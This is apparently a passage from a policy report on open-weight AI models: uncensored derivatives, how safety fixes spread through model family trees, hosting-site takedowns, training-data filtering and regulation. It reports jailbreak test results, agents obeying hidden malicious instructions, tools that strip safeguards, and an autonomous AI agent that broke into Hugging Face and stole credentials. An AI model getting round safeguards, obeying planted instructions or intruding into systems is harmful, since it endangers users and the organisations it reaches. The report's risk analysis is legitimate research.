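Government evaluators test widely used models for more ordinary weaknesses. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated several DeepSeek models and found security shortcomings. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. NIST's announcement openly promotes American AI, which is a reason to want the tests repeated elsewhere, but the difference is very large.

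CAISI (2026) later called the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, "mixed". The safeguards allowed the model, acting as an agent, to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI tested the original releases of both companies' models, so its results do not show how many derivatives have the same problems.

### What downloads cannot show about use

Download counts don't distinguish a novelist who wants a violent scene from a criminal who wants working malware. Most of what they do with the model can't be observed, because it runs on their own computers. NPR found anecdotal evidence of both harmful and legitimate uses. One person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, while security researchers and police use such models to study attacks.

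10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. A classifier labelled 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, a category that included hacking and fraud, but only nine were dedicated malware generators. The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, before Heretic added to the supply of uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama, which lets a developer install a model with one command. Ollama offers the Dolphin family of uncensored models by default, and 30% of the projects use Dolphin.

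Researchers rarely see users' requests, which are better evidence of demand than downloads are. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports on requests to Hugging Face Spaces, small applications that people can use on the company's own site. Of the monitored requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. This shows demand for abuse, but the figures cover only the monitored Spaces and are weak evidence about people who run image generators at home.

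Some evidence suggests that the added harm is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although ready-made copies make the skill less important. Removing refusals can also damage a model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes measurable performance losses, especially in the largest models. In Sokhansanj's test, only 3.2% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, which shows that the models could still produce sensible text but not that their instructions would work.

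Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety of closed models, as results for GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The UK government's AI security institute (AISI) also lists benefits of open weights, including safety research that outsiders could not otherwise do. The added harm therefore depends on what an uncensored model lets someone do that a closed model or a search engine would not. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

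That judgement concerned much weaker models. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on known flaws in web browsers. The model produced a working attack in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

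## Does concentration help safety fixes more than it helps harm?

Studies of epidemics suggest that treating a few heavily connected members of a network is the most efficient way to stop something from spreading. But research on software and automated decisions suggests that people who depend on the same component tend to fail together. Which finding fits open-weight models depends on how fixes and flaws pass from one model to the next.

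### The case for repairing the most connected models

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined 814 computer viruses reported between 1996 and 2000 to explain why viruses lasted so long. Antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks of the first report, yet the typical lifetime was six to nine months for viruses that infected programs and about 14 months for two other kinds. They concluded that a virus's survival depended more on whether people protected their computers than on how soon a remedy existed.

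In their model, a healthy computer linked to an infected one catches the virus at rate ν. Infected computers recover at rate δ and can then catch it again. The virus persists if λ = ν/δ is above the threshold

λ<sub>c</sub> = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per computer and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number. If each of 1,000 computers has four links, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. Now suppose that 990 of them have three links and ten have 103. The average is still four, but the threshold falls to about 0.035. In a large network whose links follow a power law like Barabási and Albert's, it falls towards zero, so even a weakly infectious virus can survive.

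In *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, Dezső and Barabási studied how best to use a limited supply of cures. Curing computers at random leaves the threshold at zero. If the chance of curing a computer rises with its number of links as k<sup>α</sup>, the threshold becomes αm<sup>α−1</sup>, where m is the number of links each newcomer makes. This is above zero for any positive α, so a policy can work even if it misses some of the most connected computers. Favoring connected computers also takes fewer cures. At λ = 0.75, random treatment uses about 0.43 cures per computer per time step indefinitely, while with α = 1 the threshold is 1 and the virus dies out.

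The result does not hold for every network. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that the threshold stays above zero when a computer's neighbours are mostly linked to one another. But *Recoverable prevalence in growing scale-free networks and the effective immunization* found that protecting the most connected computers also worked in simulations of a growing email network.

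Open-weight models seem well suited to this approach. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models connected with applications on the Hub and found that 90.1% descended from 161 base models. A safety team with limited time could start with those base models.

### The case against shared components

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They reported that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so the makers of a computer worm had to guess very little about their targets. Backup machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on all of them. To protect against that, an organisation needs different kinds of systems.

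The same report gives a reason to doubt that a dominant supplier can fix things quickly. Microsoft had issued 39 patches in 2003 by mid-September, about one every six days. Many home users didn't know how to keep up, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install changes they hadn't tested. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the machines in a government or critical industry. An industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the report, so it is advocacy, but the point about shared flaws does not depend on who published it.

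A flaw in a model's weights can't spread on its own the way a worm can spread between Windows computers. The closest parallel to a worm is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, since anyone can post it online and it will often work on the model's derivatives too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing can do damage even when nothing goes wrong. In their theory, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Here is an invented case with three candidates, of whom only one is outstanding:

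| | Outstanding candidate ranked first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own ranking | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The shared algorithm | 55% | 26% | 19% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate whenever the algorithm ranks her first or second, which happens 81% of the time. If both rank the candidates themselves, the chance is 82.5%, because the second firm, judging independently, can correct the first firm's mistake. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and together they hire slightly worse candidates.

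The loss in this example is small, and a later analysis suggests it usually would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the worst possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concluded that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The argument also depends on firms competing for the same people. If two patients ask the same model for medical advice, a good answer to one doesn't leave less for the other.

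In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked for shared failures in models they trained on standard research datasets. They divided the share of people whom every model gets wrong by the share expected if the models failed independently. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people, we would expect both to fail the same 1% by chance. If both actually fail 4%, the score is 4. Models trained on the same records generally scored higher than models trained on separate samples from the same population, even though the two groups had almost the same average accuracy.

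Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. For photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model, shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch. When Bommasani and colleagues adapted the language model RoBERTa for text tasks, failures overlapped most if they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, and less if they fine-tuned the whole model. By this logic, quantized copies should share almost all of a base model's failures, while fine-tunes should lose some and add others.

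### How far a fix travels down a family tree

The epidemic argument depends on features that AI model family trees lack. In epidemic models, infection passes both ways along a link, and a cured computer can catch the virus again from its neighbours. A derivative inherits its parent's traits once, when its maker copies the weights, and it can't pass the old flaw back to a repaired parent. A flaw also has no threshold below which it dies out by itself, because an old copy stays as it is until someone replaces or deletes it.

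Suppose that each maker adopts a fix from the parent model with probability p, and can only get it once the parent has it. If n(d) is the number of derivatives d generations below the base model, the expected reach of a fix is

R = Σ<sub>d</sub> n(d) p<sup>d</sup>.

Suppose a base model has 100 children and 200 grandchildren, and 30% of models adopt a fix once their parent has it. The fix reaches 30 children and 18 grandchildren, or 48 of the 300 derivatives. A flaw that was in the base model from the start could be in nearly all 300.

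Every copy of a model starts with the safeguards built in before release, just as it starts with the model's flaws. Further training may weaken these safeguards, but nobody has to deliver them separately. This is the strongest reason to think concentration could help safety, but it applies to what developers do before release rather than to fixes they make later.

For later fixes, the most useful people to persuade may be the makers of models in the middle of the tree. Suppose all 200 grandchildren in the example descend from two of the children, much as most of the Granite 3.1 tree descends from two fine-tunes. Persuading the makers of those two to adopt the fix raises its expected reach from 48 to about 91. Persuading the makers of two childless models would raise it by between one and two. Dezső and Barabási's advice to target the best-connected points therefore still works, but for a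 different reason, since a fix can't reach a model's descendants if the model's maker ignores it.

The makers of grandchildren could also apply the developer's change directly to their own weights, if it still works there. At the same 30% uptake, the fix would reach 90 of the 300.

Real trees are shallower than this example. In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 150,000 fine-tunes are one step from the start of their tree, 30,000 are two steps away and 11,000 are further. If every original developer released a fix and p were 0.3, the fixes would reach about 48,000 of the 191,072 fine-tunes, or 25%. If every fine-tune were one step away, they would reach 30%. Depth therefore reduces reach by only about five percentage points, far less than low uptake at each step does.

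Some flaws don't come from the base model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models on the Hub that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for what their files contained rather than how the models answered. Of the 3,765 that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Looking at children instead, 136 flagged models had 419 between them, of which 43 were flagged. The true number of affected children is probably higher, since the scanner may not have checked them all. But if most unsafe files first appear in the derivative, repairing the base model would do little about them.

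### Does one large family get more people fixed?

Users matter more than models, and a second calculation counts them. The expected share of all users that a fix reaches is

C = s × u × (f + (1 − f) × r),

where s is the family's share of users, u is the uptake among people who are offered the fixed version, f is the share of the family's users who get their files directly from the developer, and r is the chance that a repackager rebuilds its copies for the rest. All the numbers that follow are hypothetical. With s = 0.5, u = 0.3, f = 0.5 and r = 0.4, coverage is 10.5%. Out of 1,000 people, 500 use the family, 350 can get a fixed version from their usual source, and 105 install it.

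This assumes that the developer makes a fix. If the chance of that is 0.3, expected coverage is 3.15%. Suppose the same 500 users were instead split equally among ten families, all with the same kind of flaw, and each developer independently had a 0.3 chance of making a fix. Each family would contribute a tenth as much, so total expected coverage would still be 3.15%.

Coverage varies less with ten families than with one. With one family, there is a 70% chance that nobody gets a fix and a 30% chance that 10.5% of people do. With ten, the chance that nobody gets one is under 3%, and coverage is usually fairly close to the average. The standard deviation falls from 4.8 percentage points to 1.5.

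Concentration raises the average only if the developers of popular models are more likely to act, if repackagers follow them more closely, or if their users are more willing to update:

| One family with half of all users | Developer acts | Repackagers rebuild | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a small family | 30% | 40% | 3.15% |
| Repackagers follow more closely | 30% | 80% | 4.05% |
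| Developer acts more often | 60% | 40% | 6.3% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 8.1% |

In this example, doubling the developer's chance of acting helps much more than doubling the repackagers' chance, because half the users don't depend on repackagers. The difference would be smaller for a model family whose users mostly run GGUF files.

Attackers may respond to popularity too. If the effort they put into each family is proportional to its share of users, and a successful attack affects all of those users, expected harm is proportional to the sum of the squared shares, known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is 0.10 for ten equal families and 0.30 for one family with half the users and five with a tenth each, so expected harm is three times as high in the second case. If developers' efforts to fix flaws rise with popularity in the same way, the benefit triples as well. Concentration therefore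 favours attackers or developers depending on whose efforts respond more strongly to popularity.

Even if average harm is the same, people may have reason to prefer ten model families to one. Variation doesn't matter much when harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected, but concentration is worse when harm grows faster than that. If one hospital's triage model fails, ambulances can go to another hospital, but not if every hospital in the city runs the same model and they all fail on the same day. This is Geer and colleagues' argument for diversity, and it holds even if a dominant developer is as diligent as ten small ones.

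But ten families may not fail independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs, although each model came from a different company. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined similarity between models that share a developer, an architecture or a size. If safety failures in ten equal families had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance in the total number of people affected would be 82% of what it would be if everyone used a single family. If the failures were independent, it would be 10%.

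That calculation probably understates the value of diversity. Models' forecasts can be wrong together because an event surprised everyone, so shared forecasting errors are weak evidence that two models have the same security flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the researchers' choice of baseline, models and questions. Different model families should be more likely to share flaws that come from common training data or shared software than flaws that come from one developer's own mistakes.

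### Do popular models get better care?

Some evidence links popularity to more frequent maintenance. Castaño and colleagues found that frequently maintained models had far more downloads than neglected ones. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* reports a weak positive correlation between how often applications on the Hub are updated and how many likes they have. The paper attributes this to updates making applications more popular, but popularity could equally give developers a reason to keep working on them. Neither study separates safety fixes from other changes, and the second is about applications rather than models.

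There are also clear exceptions. Runway had stopped maintaining Stable Diffusion 1.5 before it withdrew the model, and Llama remained one of the most used families after Meta stopped updating it. Large companies have more staff to make fixes, but they also have newer models to work on.

Repackagers pay attention to famous models at release. Unsloth had Qwen3.8-27B before the public did, and it improved its own copies within a week. That makes a quick rebuild plausible, though a repackager gets more attention for offering a popular new model than for replacing an old file.

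Even when a model is heavily used, safety fixes may barely reach the people who build on it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads that the scanner had flagged for its pickle file. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 applications on the Hub, and had 24 fine-tunes. Only four of the fine-tunes used the safer safetensors format, and even those may have changed because newer software saves files that way by default. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in how 817 repositories loaded flagged models, and found no sign of developers checking where a model came from or whether its file was safe.

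This is a single case with no matching figure for obscure models, so it can't show whether popularity helped. It does suggest that a large audience isn't enough to make p high. Popular models probably have a better chance of getting a fix from their developer, but the evidence that repackagers and other makers then pass it on more reliably is much weaker.

### Harms that need only one copy

The calculations so far treat every user alike. That makes sense for a model that gives bad medical advice, because harm falls roughly in line with the number of people still using the faulty version. But even if a fix reaches 999 of 1,000 copies, someone determined to misuse the model can look for the last one, or may have saved an old copy before the fix came out.

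*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

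Harms therefore differ in how much a fix can do:

| Harm | What it mostly depends on | Effect of fixing half the copies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or insecure code given to ordinary users | How many people use the faulty version | Roughly halves it |
| Malicious code hidden in a model file | How many people load the file | Roughly halves it |
| Casual misuse, such as making sexual images of a classmate | How easily people find a suitable model | Some reduction, if unsafe copies become harder to find |
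| Determined misuse, such as planning a biological attack | Whether one capable copy is available | Almost none |

Reach matters for some harms even though one copy of a model is enough for any one offender. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A skilled offender could modify a generator without help, but ready-made versions on a popular site let many more people make this material.

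Concentration makes little difference to determined misuse, because a model with 0.1% of downloads is just as available as one with 50%. The risk depends on how many models are capable enough to help with misuse and how many of those lack a safeguard that is hard to remove. Suppose ten developers have models at a dangerous level, and each has a 90% chance of building in a safeguard that works. The chance that all ten succeed is only 35%, compared with 90% if there were one such developer. Having fewer capable models would therefore reduce this risk, but concentrating users on one of the same ten would not.

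The safeguard also has to survive changes to the weights. Users can easily switch off a filter that runs alongside a model, and further training can remove a habit of refusing. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because knowledge a model never learned is hard to add later. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields and poorly for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues also expect that enough training on enough data could undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it too difficult for most people.

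### What fast turnover changes

The leading families of language models have replaced one another within a couple of years, so many users will abandon a faulty model without installing a fix. If the number of users halves every six months, only a quarter remain after a year, even if nobody installs the fix. When a harm depends on how many people use the model, this decline can reduce it more than a patch would. But the successor may have the same flaw or a new one, and some old models, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, keep their users for years.

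Turnover also makes timing more important. Suppose a base model attracts ten new fine-tunes a week for 30 weeks and none after that. A fix to its files at the end of week 3 comes before 270 of the 300 fine-tunes, while a fix at the end of week 27 comes before only 30. Public discussion of a model lasts about six weeks on average, so if a developer takes months to prepare a fix, most people who wanted to build on the model may have already done so. By then the developer's staff are probably busy with the next release.

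Turnover does not protect against determined misuse, because old copies remain available after everyone else has moved on, and new models are usually more capable. Having to remove the safeguards from each new release might once have caused a useful delay, but programs such as Heretic now automate much of that work.

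## What can hosting sites, developers and regulators do at the concentrated points?

A hosting site can delete a model quickly, but users can upload it again somewhere else. Civitai, the image-model site where researchers had counted more than 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity", tested this on a large scale in May 2025. In *Policy Update* (2025), the company said it would remove every model and image of a real person, even harmless ones. It needed to finish within the week to continue talks with payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new American and European rules.

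### Takedowns and re-uploads

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to two University of Zurich researchers. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on the Hub in July. Volunteers had organised on Discord to save the models, and some shared software for uploading them in batches.

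The copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so searching the Hub for a celebrity's name would not find them. The volunteers ran a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, old address or hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) and get a link to the copy.

About one in ten of the deleted models was back on a single other site within two months. The ban may still have reduced casual use, because people now had to know about the archive, but there are no download figures to show by how much.

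Hugging Face could use the same hashes to block exact copies as people upload them. An uploader could get around this by changing one number in the file, so comparing the weights themselves would work better.

Hugging Face's rules were less strict than Civitai's. They banned sexual content made without consent, but did not explicitly ban models that imitate real people. Many such models can make both ordinary and sexual pictures, so a moderator has to judge what each one is for. Civitai's blanket rule is easier to enforce, at the cost of removing satire too. (Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin.)

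Enforcement was also patchy. In July 2025, Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face a list of models made for sexual images of celebrities. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of them but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. The company has broad powers to do more. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that Hugging Face can suspend accounts, and that uploaders must reduce the risks of any model that could generate child sexual abuse material before they share it.

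Payment companies can pressure several sites at once. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, the model-sharing site Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason as Civitai. Tensor.Art called the restriction temporary.

### Gates, warnings and rankings

A gate makes people request access before they can download a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, developers choose whether to use one, and users must share their username and email address. A gate won't stop a determined person, who can give a throwaway address or find an ungated copy. But it gives the developer a list of people to email about a fix. Direct notices raised the patching rate for the Heartbleed flaw by nearly half.

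Warnings on a model's page often depend on the model's owner. Hugging Face's older instructions for its "not for all audiences" label tell users to propose the label and wait for the owner to accept it. Few owners accepted the requests to add safetensors files, so a host that wants safety warnings to appear should add them itself.

It could do this through the base-model tags. If Alibaba marked a model as faulty, the Hub could show a warning on every page that names it as a parent. Uploaders rarely write such warnings themselves. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 usable models on the Hub in 2024 and found that only 2.2% had risk documentation. Among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have such documentation.

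Automatic warnings on model pages would miss the many derivatives with no recorded parent. They would also miss people whose software downloads the files without opening the page. A message that appears when a program loads the model would reach some of those people.

A host can scan every file without help from uploaders. Scanning finds dangerous code, but it can't detect whether a chat model will explain how to make a weapon. If the host only labels a flagged file, people may keep using it, as they did with the sentiment classifier that had 655,000 downloads.

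Ranking a model lower in search results would mostly affect people who browse. It could make casual misuse less common, but the Civitai archive didn't depend on the Hub's search, and neither do programs that request a model by name. No one seems to have published a test of how much a lower rank reduces downloads of unsafe models.

Hugging Face has far more control over Spaces, the applications that run on its own site. A letter to the company from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a finding by the watchdog AI Forensics that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The company could filter every request and image on Spaces, as the developer of a closed model can, and users could not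 remove the filter by changing the weights. The filter would not affect people who run the same model at home.

### Safeguards that derivatives inherit

Developers can also act before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
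2. Software flagged any training document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main collection.
3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed everything flagged. In the milder version, a second program rechecked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

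The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. For comparison, they attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that scrambles how a model internally processes harmful text.

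| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text | No change | Protection soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on biological-threat text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Model uses it | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tuning and then giving it the passage | Fails | Fails |

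The result for harmless text matters most for model family trees, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken other safeguards. If the base model never learned the dangerous material, its fine-tunes should lack it too, without any action by their makers.

Protection against deliberate attack is more limited. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing time, since the data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. But if one group pays this and publishes the data or the resulting fine-tune, everyone else can download it.

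The experiments also used small, text-only models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts. The failed attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data suggests that success may not carry over to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues also found no consistent benefit in models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text.

Other methods try to make a finished model resist further training. O'Brien and colleagues' survey of earlier work found that attackers consistently undid these safeguards within several hundred training steps. One well-known method, TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. Two later studies found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable.

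A developer can't filter the training data of a model it has already released. But the developers of the leading model families release new versions often, so filtering the data for the next version could reach many users. If Alibaba did this, its one decision would affect every derivative of that version.

### What repackagers could promise

Repackagers could agree to rebuild their copies whenever the original developer fixes a model, and to upload the new file in place of the old one. For quantized copies, this is mostly a matter of organisation. If 1% of the repackager RichardErkhov's 26,000 models got a safety fix each year, the account would have to rebuild about five a week, which a script could do.

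The script needs to know that a fix exists and which copies it affects. The base-model tag names a repository and not a version, so it isn't enough. Signed lineage records could fill the gap:

1. Alibaba publishes the hash of each weight file and signs the list with a private key that only Alibaba has.
2. Unsloth converts the file and publishes a signed record with Alibaba's hash, the hash of its own file, and the software and settings it used.
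3. If Alibaba finds a fault, it publishes a signed notice with the old hash and the hash of the repaired file.
4. Unsloth's script sees the notice and rebuilds the copy. A program such as LM Studio can also check the hash of a user's file and offer the new one.

A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true or that the model is safe. Anyone can check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings and comparing the hashes. A fine-tune is much harder to check, because its maker may not share the training data and repeated training rarely gives identical weights.

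A few large repackagers could make a big difference, but they have little reason to start alone because their records are useful only once developers publish notices and desktop programs read them. A host could help by automatically creating records for conversions made with its own tools.

Repackagers could also decline to copy models with their safeguards removed. Three accounts make about half of those copies. But the conversion software is free, so other people could soon replace those accounts, and uncensored models also have legitimate uses.

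### European rules for people who modify models

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties then apply only to the modification.

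Almost no fine-tune comes close to the one-third threshold. When someone trains all of a model's parameters, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the modifier would have to train on about a third as much text as the original developer did. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the original 550 billion, and would have needed 600 times as many to reach one third. People who remove refusals by editing the weights directly do little or no training, so they use even less computing.

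For modifiers who cannot find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set a fallback threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for ordinary general-purpose models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so modifying a model with 27 billion parameters would reach the threshold at about 200 billion tokens, still far more than a hobbyist would use.

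The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork they could not manage, but it is based on effort rather than danger. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore apply mainly to the original developers. Even they have lighter duties if their model is open source, unless it is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

A ban on a particular use can cover modified models regardless of how much computing went into them. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people without their consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, asks who will enforce the ban. One day is too short to judge the ban, but a regulator can find a commercial website more easily than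 a model on someone's laptop.

### The House report on Chinese models

American lawmakers have focused on where models come from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. One of their examples is Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has an assistant built on them that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

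In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare these models to the Chinese company Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that people can remove the safeguards from the newest model from Z.ai (which they call Zhipu, its older name) with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

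*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on these models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

The bill of materials would help with flaws in models from any country. A company that knows it runs a derivative of Qwen can respond when Alibaba announces a fault. But the bill can list only what the company's suppliers have recorded, so it needs better lineage records too.

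The proposed ban would reduce the number of sensitive systems exposed to a flaw in a Chinese model, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models give some reason for caution. But a ban would not repair existing copies. If contractors all moved to the same American model family, they would share its flaws. Officials would also have to decide whether an American company's fine-tune of Qwen is a Chinese model.

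Defenders of open models made their main arguments before the report appeared. The Open Source Initiative attributes the growth of open models to lower costs and users' desire for more control over how they apply AI. Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in August that American laboratories were working in silos. His point is consistent with the chairmen's call for better American open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

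The comparison with Huawei also has limits. A model running on an American company's own servers does not need to send anything back to its developer, and the developer cannot switch it off. It could still contain a backdoor, but that is a better reason to test models than to judge them by nationality alone.

### The Hub as a point of failure

Hugging Face is itself a concentrated point, and in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's computers. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, which Hugging Face did not know when it first disclosed the break-in.

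The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and checked that its own published software was clean. When the company published its account on 16 July, it was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the controls on its systems and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) describes an earlier intrusion that exposed users' authentication secrets on Spaces.

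An attacker who could replace public model files would do much more damage. The Hub counts roughly 350,000 downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 an hour, and even a program that only checks for a newer version would find the attacker's file. Replacing the file is therefore the quickest way to deliver either a fix or a malicious update. Signatures would protect users who haven't pinned a version, if the developer kept the signing key off the Hub.

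Reliance on one site also gives one company a lot of influence over which models are available. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. The Hub was banned in China at the time, so developers there could not rely on it for fixes.

A dominant site has advantages, though. Hugging Face can scan every upload, and it made safetensors the default for new models across most of the field. A single set of tags also makes it possible to trace derivatives. If the same models were spread over ten sites, a developer would have to send each fix to all ten, and a victim of deepfakes would have to ask all ten to remove a model.

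Several sites could store the same model files and share signed records of each model's origin, known faults and fixes. If the Hub went down or an attacker altered its files, users could get a copy elsewhere and check its signature. Sites would find it harder to agree on shared removal lists, since a site that wants to keep a model can ignore them.
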